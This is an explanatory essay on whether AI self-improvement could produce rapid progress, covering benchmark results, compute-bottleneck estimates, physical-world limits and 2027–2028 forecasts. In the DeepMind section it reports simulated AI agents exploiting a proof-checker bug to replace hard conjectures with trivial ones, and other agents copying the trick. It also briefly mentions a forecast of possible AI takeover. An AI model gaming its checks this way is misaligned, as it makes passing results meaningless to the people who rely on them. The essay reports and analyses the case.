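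The tasks were unusually easy to score, which matters more for w. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. But one would expect such a drop if models depend on a clear and quick reward. *TasteVal* also provides the research problem, so it doesn't test the choice of problems. That choice is harder to score, because experts often disagree about research ideas. On Anthropic's benchmark TASTE, which involves choosing the better of two safety research proposals, human researchers match the expected answer only an estimated 77% of the time.

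Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two existing models of self-improvement. One of them, the AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-authors use for their forecasts, depends strongly on how fast AI's research judgement improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, the result raised the chance that better judgement alone would make progress accelerate without limit from 51% to 88%, and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these estimates naive extrapolations because they assume that the trend will continue and that it also holds for leading developers' huge experiments.

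In an economic model by Tom Cunningham and others, whether AI progress sustains itself depends partly on how research spending is divided. If AI runs the whole laboratory, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range for how much discovery speeds up as researchers improve. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Partial automation could therefore fall well short of producing explosive progress.

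### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Even in a field that needs nothing else from the physical world, researchers have to wait for chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. They could also think harder about each experiment and need fewer of them. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

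Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this they estimated a σ of 2.58, which suggests that the two can easily replace each other.

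They then repeated the calculation counting only experiments close to the size of the latest models. These may be the ones that count, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Computing got cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding large experiments achieves nothing.

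Under the higher estimate of σ, a software-only explosion is plausible. Under the lower estimate, it would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this unlikely, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

Their data can't settle the question. They had only 27 observations. They also had no figures for how most of the companies divided their computing power, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which the second estimate depends on.

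The second model also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a researcher can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Better judgement could therefore relieve the shortage even if σ is close to zero. *TasteVal* is encouraging but doesn't test this, since all its experiments ran on a single chip.

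More efficient AI and more capable AI also affect the bottleneck differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency as letting the same chips do more research, and capability as shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. In the 100-day example, greater efficiency would shorten the 70 days of work. Greater capability could remove some of the other 30 days if the company spent them waiting for a human decision.

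### Drug trials, factories and customers

The case for a large w starts from tasks that computers can't speed up. In their 2025 paper on the era of experience, Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials, however quickly AI designs it. They suggest that the time physical experience takes may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

The best reply is that a slow drug trial delays medicine but not necessarily the next language model, because an AI system doesn't need a new drug to write a better training algorithm. Forecasters have made a similar point about robots. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the claim that robotics may take longer, but that automating AI research is "enough" because the automated researchers would then solve the remaining problems. The need for real-world contact would slow the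 agents that Silver and Sutton propose, which learn mainly from long experience in the world, more than it would slow a system that improves by writing code and proofs.

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, go further than Silver and Sutton by arguing that self-improvement can be no faster than the slowest physical process needed to confirm that a change is an improvement. This is true by definition for changes that need physical confirmation, but some changes, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, don't need it. Their argument is stronger for agents that do business. An agent that buys goods has to find a supplier, negotiate, pay and check the delivery, and only the delivery shows whether the supplier was honest. Ding and Wang conclude that developers should train agents in real commerce, where payments and shipments reliably show whether an agent's decisions worked. They work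 for Alibaba, which runs large online marketplaces, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, find speed limits at every stage between a new method and its effects on society. The first stage is invention, where they accept that AI might greatly speed up research into methods, but expect automation to increase gradually. The next is innovation, in which developers turn methods into products and learn from real use where they are unreliable. Then people must adopt the products and learn to use them well. The last stage, diffusion, requires organisations and laws to change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

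But self-improvement may need only the early stages to be fast. An AI company can invent a method, build it into a tool and have its own researchers use the tool the same week, without having to persuade a hospital to adopt it or get a law changed. The acceleration at Anthropic is consistent with this, since the company's own use of AI seems to have caused most of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a model that improves this way mainly gets better at helping AI researchers. What it learns about hospitals depends on transfer. Evidence from real computer work shows that transfer is substantial but uneven. A company that trains its strongest models without live internet access, as OpenAI does, also has to wait for someone to supply new information.

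### Google DeepMind's list of frictions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. It expects a shortage of data to slow progress from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations, but not to stop it. Good text may run out this decade, but developers can use computing power to produce more data through search, simulation and agents that interact with their environments. Millions of users also generate new data.

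Genewein and colleagues also consider whether AI research will get harder as the easy discoveries run out. The semiconductor industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s to keep improving chips at the same rate. A country can't train 18 times as many scientists quickly. But they estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months.

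This calculation covers only the thinking. Genewein and colleagues note that even purely digital researchers have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. The wait is longer for work on better chips, because the chips must be manufactured. Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems can't get far without testing new ideas against the physical world. If they're right, the wait could be longest for those tests, and self-improvement could proceed no faster than experimental science. Whether AI faces this limit is an open question.

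Evaluation may be a harder problem than data. A developer that wants to improve general intelligence needs a quick and reliable way to measure it, and measuring it gets harder once people can no longer judge the work. Progress on an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery would be good evidence of intelligence, but it comes slowly and irregularly. If people have to spend months judging each new model, w is large even though every experiment runs on a computer.

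Automating the judgement creates other risks. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Proof checking is about as reliable as automated judgement gets, yet because of a single bug, passing the check no longer showed that an agent had proved its conjecture.

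### What the forecasts say about 2027 and 2028

Faster progress in code and mathematics doesn't imply equally fast progress in other fields. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to "well specified tasks", and *TasteVal* used problems that could be scored quickly and precisely. Suppose waiting takes up 1% of the time needed to improve a theorem prover but 60% of the time needed to develop a drug. If AI does the rest of the work a hundred times as fast, the theorem prover improves about 50 times as fast, but drug development speeds up only about 1.7 times.

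The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed repeatedly. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo, one of its authors, considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told journalists soon afterwards that people were beginning to recognise the enormous inertia of the real world.

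By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) expected. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. They consider this milestone reached when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

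The METR report then led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts again. In November, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Their new forecast therefore relies heavily on one uncertain estimate whose main evidence outsiders can't examine.

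In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz responds more cautiously, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 |
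|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher likely; 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work | No separate figure |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher possible, but less than 50% likely | Surprising if nothing close exists by the end of the year without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Model with the trend from Jaffe and Sherburn | No separate figure | Median date for superintelligence falls late in the year |
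| OpenAI's target | None | AI researcher by March |
| Timothy Lee | Agents unlikely to spread through law, finance or mechanical engineering as they did through programming in 2026 | None |

Lee's forecast is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because such a system could transform work inside AI companies while most law firms still used AI mainly for research and drafting. The forecast could even be compatible with AI that is capable of all white-collar work, since firms might take years to adopt it. But Lee also doubts that developers can produce that capability without slow and expensive practice on real work. For Lifland and colleagues' higher estimates to be right, AI researchers would have to find a way around that practice within months. Either skills learned in code and simulations would have to carry over to law and sales, or the researchers would need methods that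 can teach a model those jobs from very few real examples.
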